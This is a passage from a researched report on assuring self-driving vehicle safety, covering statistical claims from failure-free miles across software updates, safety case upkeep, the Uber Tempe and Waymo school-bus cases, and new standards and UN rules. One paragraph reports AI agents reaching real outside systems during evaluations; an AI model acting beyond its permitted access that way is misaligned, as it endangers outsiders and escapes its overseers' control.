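Zhao and colleagues take a design goal 100 times better than the human death rate, and an assessor who is 90% confident that the car achieves it. In the worst case, the remaining 10% belongs to a car that only just misses the human rate, because testing is slowest to expose such a car. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Writing p for the human rate and g for the design goal, the number of clean miles n follows from

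9 × e^((p − g)n) = 19, so n ≈ 69 million miles.

The 69 million miles are a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study, but only because the assessor is already 90% confident before the driving starts. The driving raises that confidence only to 95%. An assessor who started at 10% would need 476 million miles. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal.

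A single death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.88 billion if one person does.

Ninety per cent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) think such a system could plausibly be free of dangerous faults on a heavy truck in a mine. They would not claim this for cars sold to the public, because dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple system to detect.

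### Letting the old version's miles count

The method can also combine the records of two versions. The assessor gives a probability θ that the old version meets its design goal and a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case consists of three possibilities.

| Possibility | Initial probability | What the old version's clean miles do |
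|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the design goal | φ + θ − 1 | Make it more likely |
| Both versions just miss the required rate | 1 − θ | Make it less likely |
| The old version is almost perfect, and the new one just misses the required rate | 1 − φ | Make it more likely |

If the old version has driven a clean miles and the new one b, the theorem gives the confidence that the new version meets the required rate p as

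G / (G + B + N), where

G = (φ + θ − 1) × e^(−g(a + b))

B = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b))

N = (1 − φ) × e^(−pb).

Each term is one row of the table, weighted by how well it explains the clean miles. The old miles reduce B, the case in which both versions are bad, but they do nothing to reduce N, the case in which the update did the damage. Only the new version's own miles can do that. (If φ and θ add up to 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero.)

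Suppose θ is 90% and the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the update did no harm, the new version needs 19 million clean miles. These values give G ≈ 0.882, B ≈ 0.038 and N ≈ 0.008, so the confidence is 0.882 / 0.928, or 95%. Other values of φ give the following distances.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed, ignoring the old record | New miles needed, counting 69 million old miles |
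|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 73 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues put the last figure at around 170 million. With 80% confidence in the update, 69 million miles of evidence from the old version reduce the new testing needed by only 17 million miles. Even with 99% confidence, the new version needs almost two months of testing, but the fleet's software changes every month.

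Under the formula, more clean miles from the old version reduce confidence in the new one beyond a certain point. A very long record suggests that the old version is almost perfect, and the assessor's statement doesn't rule out that the new one is worse in exactly that case. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect by requiring the assessor to be able to say that the new version is no worse with probability φ *however safe the old one is*.

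Under that condition, a longer old record always helps, but it can raise confidence in an untested new version no higher than φ. If φ is 99%, a long enough record could in theory meet a 95% requirement with no new miles. If φ is 90%, no record is long enough, and the new version has to drive about 69 million clean miles itself. The theorem covers only the limit of a very long old record, so a company can't use it to calculate exactly how much credit a record of ordinary length deserves.

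### What can justify "no worse"

The result therefore depends mostly on φ, which must come from evidence about the change. Salako and colleagues give six examples of such evidence. One of the strongest is adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed, so it must be at least as safe. Removing a known fault is also good evidence, although repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Using a better development process is weaker evidence, because such a process tends to produce better systems but can still produce a bad one.

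Retraining a driving network fits none of these examples well, because a network that learns to handle one situation can get worse at another. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also note that companies may change a car to improve its performance, which gives no reason to expect the car to be safer.

An assessor could estimate φ from how often past updates made the car less safe, but the test-length formula applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one update in 100 does harm, a company would need about 300 harmless updates in a row. At one a month, that takes 25 years. The company would also need a way to recognise a harmful update, which is hard because deaths are rare. A 99% figure for a monthly release is therefore likely to rest on judgement, or on simulations and repeated trials that detect harm sooner than counting deaths would.

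Small doubts about each release also add up. If each release has an independent 1% chance of making the car less safe, there is an 11% chance that at least one of a year's 12 releases will do so. The theorems cover a single change, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe them as a first step towards handling many.

The same reasoning can apply when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their invented example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They don't derive the 90% from the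 two percentages, so an assessor could reasonably choose a different confidence level, which would change how many summer scenarios the winter ones replace. They leave software changes to future work.

### Claiming a few months at a time

A company can also make a smaller claim: that the fleet will probably have no accident in the next few months, rather than that its death rate is below some tiny number. Bishop and colleagues assume an assessor who gives some probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 92%, a period of accident-free operation supports 95% confidence that the next period, five times as long, will also be accident-free. After two months without an accident, a fixed fleet of mining trucks could run for another ten.

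A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With vehicles joining at a constant rate, one clean year supports only about another year and a half. In one example, the company quadruples production after five years, and the period it can vouch for drops from 7.2 years to 4.5, then takes about three more years to recover. Managers could use such a calculation to decide how fast to expand.

This approach suits vehicles with simple tasks, closed sites and few updates. A single accident destroys the accumulated confidence, and Bishop and colleagues have not yet worked out how to rebuild it within this method. They also assume the chance of failure stays constant. With monthly releases, each version starts without a record, and the company can use evidence from earlier months only if it shows the update did not reduce safety. The smaller claim needs much less driving, but it still depends on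 φ.

### Keeping the safety case in step

Whichever evidence survives a design change, engineers have to revise the safety case that cites it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes a three-phase life cycle for the safety argument. In the first phase, baselining, engineers choose an argument structure that is not tied to any particular vehicle. In the second, evolution, they adapt it to their system by filling in placeholders, removing claims that don't apply and adding missing ones. The third, continuous maintenance, begins when the vehicle enters service. Engineers attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits, to individual claims and investigate whenever a measurement goes outside its limit.

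The paper's example is an automated truck that drives between freight hubs but not in heavy snow. One claim in the argument is that the truck correctly detects snowfall, and a suitable indicator is how often it misses snow. If it misses snow too often, the engineers may conclude that they set the limit on misses badly and correct only that limit. They may instead have to improve the sensors or narrow the operational domain, and then restructure the argument to match. Sometimes the general structure of the argument is at fault. In the example, it contains claims that the truck notices when it leaves its domain, but no claim that it then carries out the manoeuvre to reach a safe state. The engineers add that claim for this truck and should also correct the general structure for later projects.

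Indicators also need enough data. If the truck is allowed to miss snow at most once in 1,000 times, it takes about 3,000 correct detections in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A version released in April might be replaced before it encounters any snow, so the claim would depend on simulation or on an earlier version's record. The life cycle gives engineers a procedure for revising the argument, but the paper demonstrates it only on this small fragment, and a full argument for a specific operational domain is still to come.

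Engineers must also find out which claims a design change affects. Diagrams of safety arguments usually refer to outside documents by name, so someone has to check them by hand. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) links the argument directly to the engineering models. It uses an international standard format that can record where a design model, hazard analysis or proof is stored, and it attaches rules that each item's contents must satisfy.

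For example, a claim about stopping distance might have a rule that the top speed is at most 2 metres per second. If an engineer raises the top speed to 3 metres per second in the design model, the software can mark the claim for review.

Wei and colleagues built a prototype tool and applied their approach to an autonomous underwater vehicle. During development, the tool can check the argument together with the models it cites, call a theorem prover for formal evidence, check the argument's logic and trace the effects of a change. They also describe a prototype that re-evaluates the argument using data collected in operation. This demonstration, by the tool's developers on one vehicle, makes a good case that the links can work. Measuring how many affected claims such a tool misses would require comparing its results with a careful manual review over a series of real changes.

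A tool of this kind could flag that a robotaxi company's safety case still cites miles driven by last month's software, but it could not determine how many of those miles still count as evidence. To establish that, the engineers would have to add a claim that the update did no harm, state how confident they are in it, and support that figure with evidence about the change and about how earlier updates turned out.

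## Trials in the real world, release and later changes

A company eventually has to test its system among people who had no part in designing it. A physical prototype can injure them, so the trial needs a hazard analysis and safety case separate from those for the finished product.

A trial has hazards that the finished product does not. Its hazard analysis has to consider a safety driver who is looking at a phone, whereas a finished robotaxi has no safety driver. A test car may also run with some of its factory-fitted protections switched off because they interfere with the new equipment, and its software may change every week. The safety case for a trial can assume that the software will make mistakes, but it must then show that something else will keep those mistakes from hurting anyone. It covers only the software version, streets and supervisors used in that trial.

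### Widening exposure in stages

Developers can limit the danger by exposing more people to a system only as the evidence for its safety improves. The table shows how this might work for a driverless car. The conditions are illustrative, and a real plan would put numbers on most of them.

| Stage | Entry condition | Data to collect | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track | The team has analysed the hazards of the trial, and the emergency stop works without the driving software | Braking and detection distances, and supervisors' reactions to deliberate faults | The emergency stop fails, or the car does something dangerous that the simulator did not predict |
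| Public roads with a trained supervisor | The car handles every type of road user in the hazard log, and supervisors react within the time available | Takeovers, near misses and where the supervisor is looking | The car hits someone or fails to respond to a person in its path, or supervisors look away too often |
| Limited domain without a supervisor | Supervisors no longer need to prevent harm, and the car can reach a safe state by itself | Near misses, traffic offences, complaints, and questions to remote staff with their answers | Someone is hurt, an offence recurs after a fix, or an assumption in the safety case proves false |
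| Wider domain | Engineers have analysed how the new conditions differ from the old | The same data, kept separate for the new conditions | As before, with a return to the old domain if the fault affects only the new one |

A stop condition should apply to every car with the same software. The team should write the condition down before the stage begins, as with the rules for ending the prototyping loop. Someone outside the development team should have the power to enforce it.

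The hardest step is removing the supervisor. When a supervisor takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done, so engineers have to replay the situation in simulation to find out whether the takeover prevented a crash. The supervisor may also provide less protection than planned. In *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, LaCelle and Hill (2021) argue that people make poor safety drivers and that staged deployment with people in the loop may not be feasible. Their argument is mostly about drivers without formal training, but the safety driver in the 2018 Uber collision had completed a three-week course.

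### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver was at the wheel. The fullest account is the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table is based on the report's log of how the software classified the woman.

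| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
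| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, many of them stationary.

Uber's designers had also not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Yet Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train drivers to watch for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

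The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to let the safety driver act, but the software did not warn her when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

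Removing the delay would not have been enough by itself, because Uber also allowed deceleration to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The speeds in the log imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Braking from that point within the limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

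The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research in the UK tested an ordinary XC90 on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

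The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards where she kept it. If a driver looks away a third of the time, at moments unrelated to the danger, even perfect reactions the rest of the time can only cut the risk to about a third of its original level. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

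Investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of deficient safety requirements causing an accident. The two explanations are compatible, but the one about requirements is more useful to engineers. Trial planners should also expect safety drivers to watch less closely as the software improves.

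In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut its crew from two people to one, which weakened supervision but let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even with so few checks, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. A stop condition for supervisor attention might have halted the trial at that point.

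Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Guidelines from SAE International, an engineering society, had covered the training and oversight of safety drivers since 2015 but set no performance criteria. Uber's crash record also gave little warning, since another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

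Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it started again in December 2018, each car carried two people and had a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a manager if the driver looked away for several seconds. Engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The new software accounted for the possibility that people might cross the road anywhere, kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and braked hard even when it could only make a crash less severe. Uber also set up an independent safety department.

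Uber restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. An attentive driver should have seen the woman in Tempe from 243 feet away. The Uber car covered that distance in 3.9 seconds, while a car traveling at 25 mph would take 6.6 seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is good evidence that the engineers had fixed that case but weak evidence about others, because they knew which crash they were trying to prevent. Few of these changes depended on anything Uber learned from the crash, so it could have made most of them earlier.

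### Monitoring the assumptions of the safety case

Even after a well-run trial, a safety case contains many predictions. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose using the safety case to decide what to monitor after release. Analysts look for arguments against each of its claims and assumptions, then specify measurements that would show whether that claim or assumption had become false. The paper contrasts this with monitoring whatever data are available or relying on engineering judgement alone. Because each measurement is linked to a claim, the developer can also argue that the monitoring is sufficient.

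Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars stay stopped while a school bus is picking up or dropping off children. In the United States, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must wait. An analysis of the claim might produce the following list.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the bus and its signals | The lights have an unfamiliar pattern | Footage from the buses, compared with the cars' logs |
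| The car waits until the signals end | The software treats the bus like an ordinary stop sign | Every departure while the signals are on |
| Remote staff answer questions about the bus correctly | They misread the image | A second person's check on a sample of answers |
| Every car has the current software | Some cars miss an update | The software version recorded with each event |

LaCelle and Hill want developers to show that they tie each item in their logs to a specific hazard and add items as they discover new hazards. In 2021, ordinary crash recorders did not capture whether a driver-assistance system was on.

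However, a car's own log can miss some failures. If the software doesn't recognise a school bus, it may record an uneventful drive past a large vehicle. The company needs evidence from an outside source, and in Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses provided it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. The Austin school district then documented 19 such passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one of these, the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

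*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) and *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (FOX 7 Austin) cover much of what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 5 November | Waymo tells the district that software updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating all the affected cars, by its own account |
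| 20 November | The district reports five violations since 5 November and demands a pause during school travel hours |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars with seven of the district's buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Waymo cars pass buses again |
| 12 January 2026 | Another pass brings the district's count to 24 |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a bus while children are boarding, according to the radio station Talk1370 |
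| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked |

The district's transport director said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all. If he was right, the violations had at least two causes, and an update that fixes one may leave the other. A car that stops and then leaves too early has recognised something but is following the wrong rule or has misread the signals, while a car that never stops may not have recognised the bus.

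The violation on 12 January had yet another cause. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped correctly and sent the right query, so better bus detection would have helped only by making the query unnecessary. A safety case that relied on correct answers from remote staff needed a way to check those answers.

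Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. A system trained to imitate the surrounding traffic would learn the wrong behaviour from a scene like this.

A short trial like the test in early December can prove little. That test lasted four hours in the district's car park, and the director said that two or three more violations followed. A car that wrongly passed one bus in every 100 would still complete 50 test approaches without an error about 60% of the time. Tests in a car park may also leave out the surrounding traffic and the remote staff.

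The violations were frequent enough to allow a better check. Before the recall, the district recorded slightly more than one a week. At that rate, the chance of four school weeks without a violation was only about 1%. Waymo could have kept its cars away from the buses until it had reproduced every known violation in simulation, then let them return and waited for four school weeks without a violation.

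The November update did not fully solve the problem. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement". The Austin violations seem to have become less frequent in December, but there were too few to be sure, and the school holidays fell in the same period. Early in 2026, Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the issue, and that he expected the final report to take one to two years. By then, Waymo may have changed the software many times.

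The latest evidence comes from NHTSA's review, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents in the regulator's earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The published filing does not show the total number of incidents. The majority can also be misleading, because the period after the fix was longer than the part of the school year before it, and more people were watching for violations. To tell whether the cars had improved, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses they encountered in each period.

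Waymo says it has had no citations since March. At Austin's earlier citation rate, that many school weeks without one would be strong evidence that later changes had worked. But the claim comes from Waymo itself, the period includes the long summer holiday, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus. The first fix clearly failed to stop the violations. NHTSA has made no finding, so as of November 2026 it is unclear whether Waymo has stopped them since.

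Austin's police also compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the people cited in the first half of the school year did not get a second citation, while Waymo had 24 citations. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. But all the cars run much the same software, so one correction should improve every car. Waymo took months to use this advantage over human drivers.

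### Who bears the risk of a public trial

The case for public trials is that some specification errors appear only around members of the public. The delivery robot on the kerb ramp is one example. Pedestrians also wave, hesitate and change their minds in ways that nobody had simulated.

This argument is sound for hazards nobody has imagined, but it does little to justify what happened in Tempe or Austin. Uber already trained its staff to expect jaywalkers. Every learner driver in Texas is supposed to know the rule about school buses, and the district was willing to lend its buses for tests. Waymo could have discovered even the remote agent's mistake if it had shown staff recorded images and scored their answers.

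Developers can also learn a lot on public roads before their software controls the car. A person drives while the software plans in the background, and engineers study where its plan differs from the driver's actions. Engineers could have found the changing classifications in Uber's software this way. The method can't show how people react to the software's driving, so the software eventually has to drive the car. The NTSB told the US Department of Transportation that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and it wanted companies to define system safety before pilot tests began.

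Most of the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so by the following March the only person in the car was an employee, and everyone else the car could hurt was outside it. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of the road where the woman died, and no company could ask everyone in them, or everyone on foot, for permission.

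The same question of consent arises with software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had reached real outside systems during evaluations. OpenAI afterwards argued for safety cases before continuing frontier training runs, which are those for its most capable models. If an agent can affect outsiders before its release, a safety case written at release comes too late to protect them.

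Since individual consent is impractical, the nearest substitute is a body that represents the people at risk and can refuse on their behalf. The Austin school district tried to act as one when it asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of at least 22 recorded passes.

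Waymo's best argument is that its cars are safer overall. The company claims that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If that is right and human drivers took over its journeys, a complete pause could have led to more injuries across the city. But Waymo could have kept its cars off just the streets with school bus stops, at the relevant times. That would have protected the children while the company found out whether the update worked, for a small loss of business.

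## What standards and regulators now require of the lifecycle

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole lifecycle, evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring once it is on the road. Most of this would be familiar to an engineer who had applied IEC 61508 in a chemical plant.

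Regulators in both aviation and medicine have kept the established lifecycle and extended it, mostly to deal with learned components and products that change after approval.

### Five documents for one robotaxi

A robotaxi company has at least five overlapping safety standards or specifications to work through. If its car fails to brake for a cyclist, there are several possible causes, and the table roughly matches each one to the document that deals with it most directly.

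| Document | Possible cause | What engineers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A connection to the brakes fails | Analyse malfunctions and build each function to its ASIL |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed, but the camera can't pick out a cyclist in fog | Search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and change the design or the specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The network's training images included few cyclists with trailers | Set safety requirements for the data and the model, and argue that both meet them |
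| ISO/TS 5083 | The car relied on help from remote staff who had no training for the situation | Set a risk target for the whole vehicle and check what its safety depends on outside the driving system |
| UL 4600 | Nobody thought about cyclists riding against the traffic | Compare the safety case with a long list of topics, and have an independent assessor check it |

ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to adapt ISO 26262 and extend ISO 21448 for components that use AI. TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, followed in April 2025 and covers the whole automated vehicle. Its contents list shows a familiar lifecycle of strategy, design, verification, validation and operation. During the strategy stage, the team must decide how much risk is acceptable before it writes the safety requirements, a decision that SACE leaves to the developer. The operation stage includes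 field monitoring and change management. The document has 38 pages of main text and more than 100 pages of annexes, mostly examples, so a company still has a lot to work out for itself.

BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their operational domain (level 4). It exempts any system that was in operation or under development before it was published. The exemption could include much of today's robotaxi industry, and it is unclear how many software updates a system can receive before it is no longer exempt.

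UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, instead lets a company follow any development process as long as its safety case covers the topics the standard lists. The Safety-Critical Systems Club similarly sets objectives without prescribing a lifecycle. The risk is that a team treats UL 4600's list as complete.

Sifakis wrote in 2018 that autonomous systems made ISO 26262 obsolete. Standards committees have kept it for malfunctions and written other documents to supplement it. This is only weak evidence that he was wrong, because it is much easier for a committee to add a standard than to withdraw one that a whole industry uses.

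### The United Nations rules

The forum approved the same requirements in two votes because countries belong to two different agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the European Union, Japan and Britain. If one party approves a car, the others accept it without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

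Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. If no more than one-fifth do so, the regulation becomes law at the end of January 2027. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to block it, which is unlikely because more than half took part in the June vote and all of them voted in favour. (UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which doesn't fit the notice.)

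Most vehicle regulations set a test and a pass mark. For automated driving systems, the forum chose to rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and reports on vehicles in use, according to the session records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

A manufacturer seeking approval under Regulation 185 first has its safety management system audited. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks, among other things, that the safety policy covers who is responsible for safety, how the company shows its commitment to it, and how staff take part in a safety culture. The audit can't show that the car is safe, but it can find that a company has nobody assigned to check. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety division in 2018, would have had trouble with this audit.

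The manufacturer must then show that its test environments are credible. A proposal from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the manufacturer to record what each set of simulation tools covers and its limitations. If a simulator gives the driving software every pedestrian's true position, the manufacturer should record that the simulator can't reveal the kind of tracking error that contributed to the Cruise dragging.

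The safety case comes next. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley, describes it as the centre of the framework, in place of a single performance figure. The authority assesses the safety case and can run its own tests in simulation, on a track or on the road. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events, and each car must store data about what its driving system did.

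The rules also require the car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", one of the three comparisons that failed to win a majority in the UK Law Commission's consultation. Under the early 2026 draft, a car that has been in a collision must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco would have broken this rule.

Current requirements leave a gap around remote staff. A British paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote support into four kinds and suggests considering new requirements for how a car should behave when the support it expects doesn't arrive. Requirements limited to missing support would not cover what happened in Austin in January, when a remote agent responded but gave the Waymo car the wrong answer about the school bus.

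### Objections from the car industry

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, told NHTSA that it supported the global regulation, but criticised much of it over about twenty pages.

One complaint is that nobody can measure a "competent and careful" driver. NHTSA has written that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not yet exist. The Alliance would use "the absence of unreasonable risk" instead, but it gives no way to measure that either. Its stronger objection is that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios without being told how many are enough. SACE handles the same problem by asking the developer to justify the list of scenarios. Under the UN rules, two authorities could disagree about the same justification.

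The Alliance also objects to regulating a company's internal processes, because a good process doesn't guarantee a safe car. That is true, but tests alone don't guarantee one either. The European Union says it added manufacturers' documentation to the tests in its approval rules because automated driving is complex. Waymo's car-park test with school buses shows why a few tests are not enough.

The most important objection for prototyping is that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the repeated development cycles on which the technology depends. The Alliance gives no example or estimate of the delay, but the problem is plausible. If a company has to revise a 1,000-page safety case for every monthly release, it will either release less often or revise carelessly. How much the documentation slows development depends largely on when engineers write it. A team that starts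 the safety argument with its first prototype has most of the work done when it applies for approval. If it waits until the end, it has to reconstruct the reasons for decisions made years earlier, and by then changing the design is expensive.

The rules are also partly intended to freeze the system at a baseline, so that authorities know which version they have approved. The Alliance's concern is stronger for changes after approval, where it wants to make small adjustments to the operational domain without applying for full recertification.

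The Alliance suggests that NHTSA audit documents and concentrate on enforcement once cars are on the road, instead of conducting a review before release. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. That concern is serious, because a rushed assessment could give a weak safety case official approval. But enforcement can be slow. More than a year after NHTSA began looking into Waymo and the school buses, it was still trying to determine whether the recall had worked.

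The UN working groups have accepted that the rules need more explanation. They planned to have a guidance document ready in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October. A British paper from the same autumn lists requirements without a matching assessment and assessments without a matching requirement, so some of the Alliance's complaints about unclear assessment have official support. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

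In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It is taking comments until at least July 2027 on 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management and behaviour after a crash.

What manufacturers should measure on the road is also unsettled. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two possible indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time until a collision if nothing changes. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance measure scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time measure scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and stretch of normal driving, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Such measures can help find events worth studying, but these results don't show that a fleet with fewer close approaches will cause fewer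 deaths.

### AMLAS and the learned component

A manufacturer can pass an audit of its management system and still not know how to show that a neural network is good enough. AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, gives a six-stage procedure for showing this. The delivery robot that must recognise a blind corner from 1.44 metres away can serve as an example, though the targets used here are invented.

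| Stage | Work on the corner detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take over the 1.44-metre requirement from the system's engineers, with a description of the robot, its camera and the building |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn it into something engineers can test on a model: the detector misses at most one corner in 1,000, in bright or dim light |
| 3. Data | Decide which images are needed, then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification |
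| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one, using only the first two sets |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on images that its developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model on the robot, test the two together, and watch for conditions that differ from those assumed |

AMLAS connects to the system lifecycle at its first and last stages. The first stage starts from the safety requirements that the system's engineers allocate to components, so it depends on their earlier hazard analysis. The last stage returns a component and a safety argument, which feed into the testing and safety case for the whole robot. At each stage the team produces part of that argument along with the technical result.

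The team can also return to earlier stages. If no model can reach one miss in 1,000, the team may need more images of dim corridors, which means returning to stage 3. If that fails too, the problem goes back to the system's engineers, who may have to change the robot's design.

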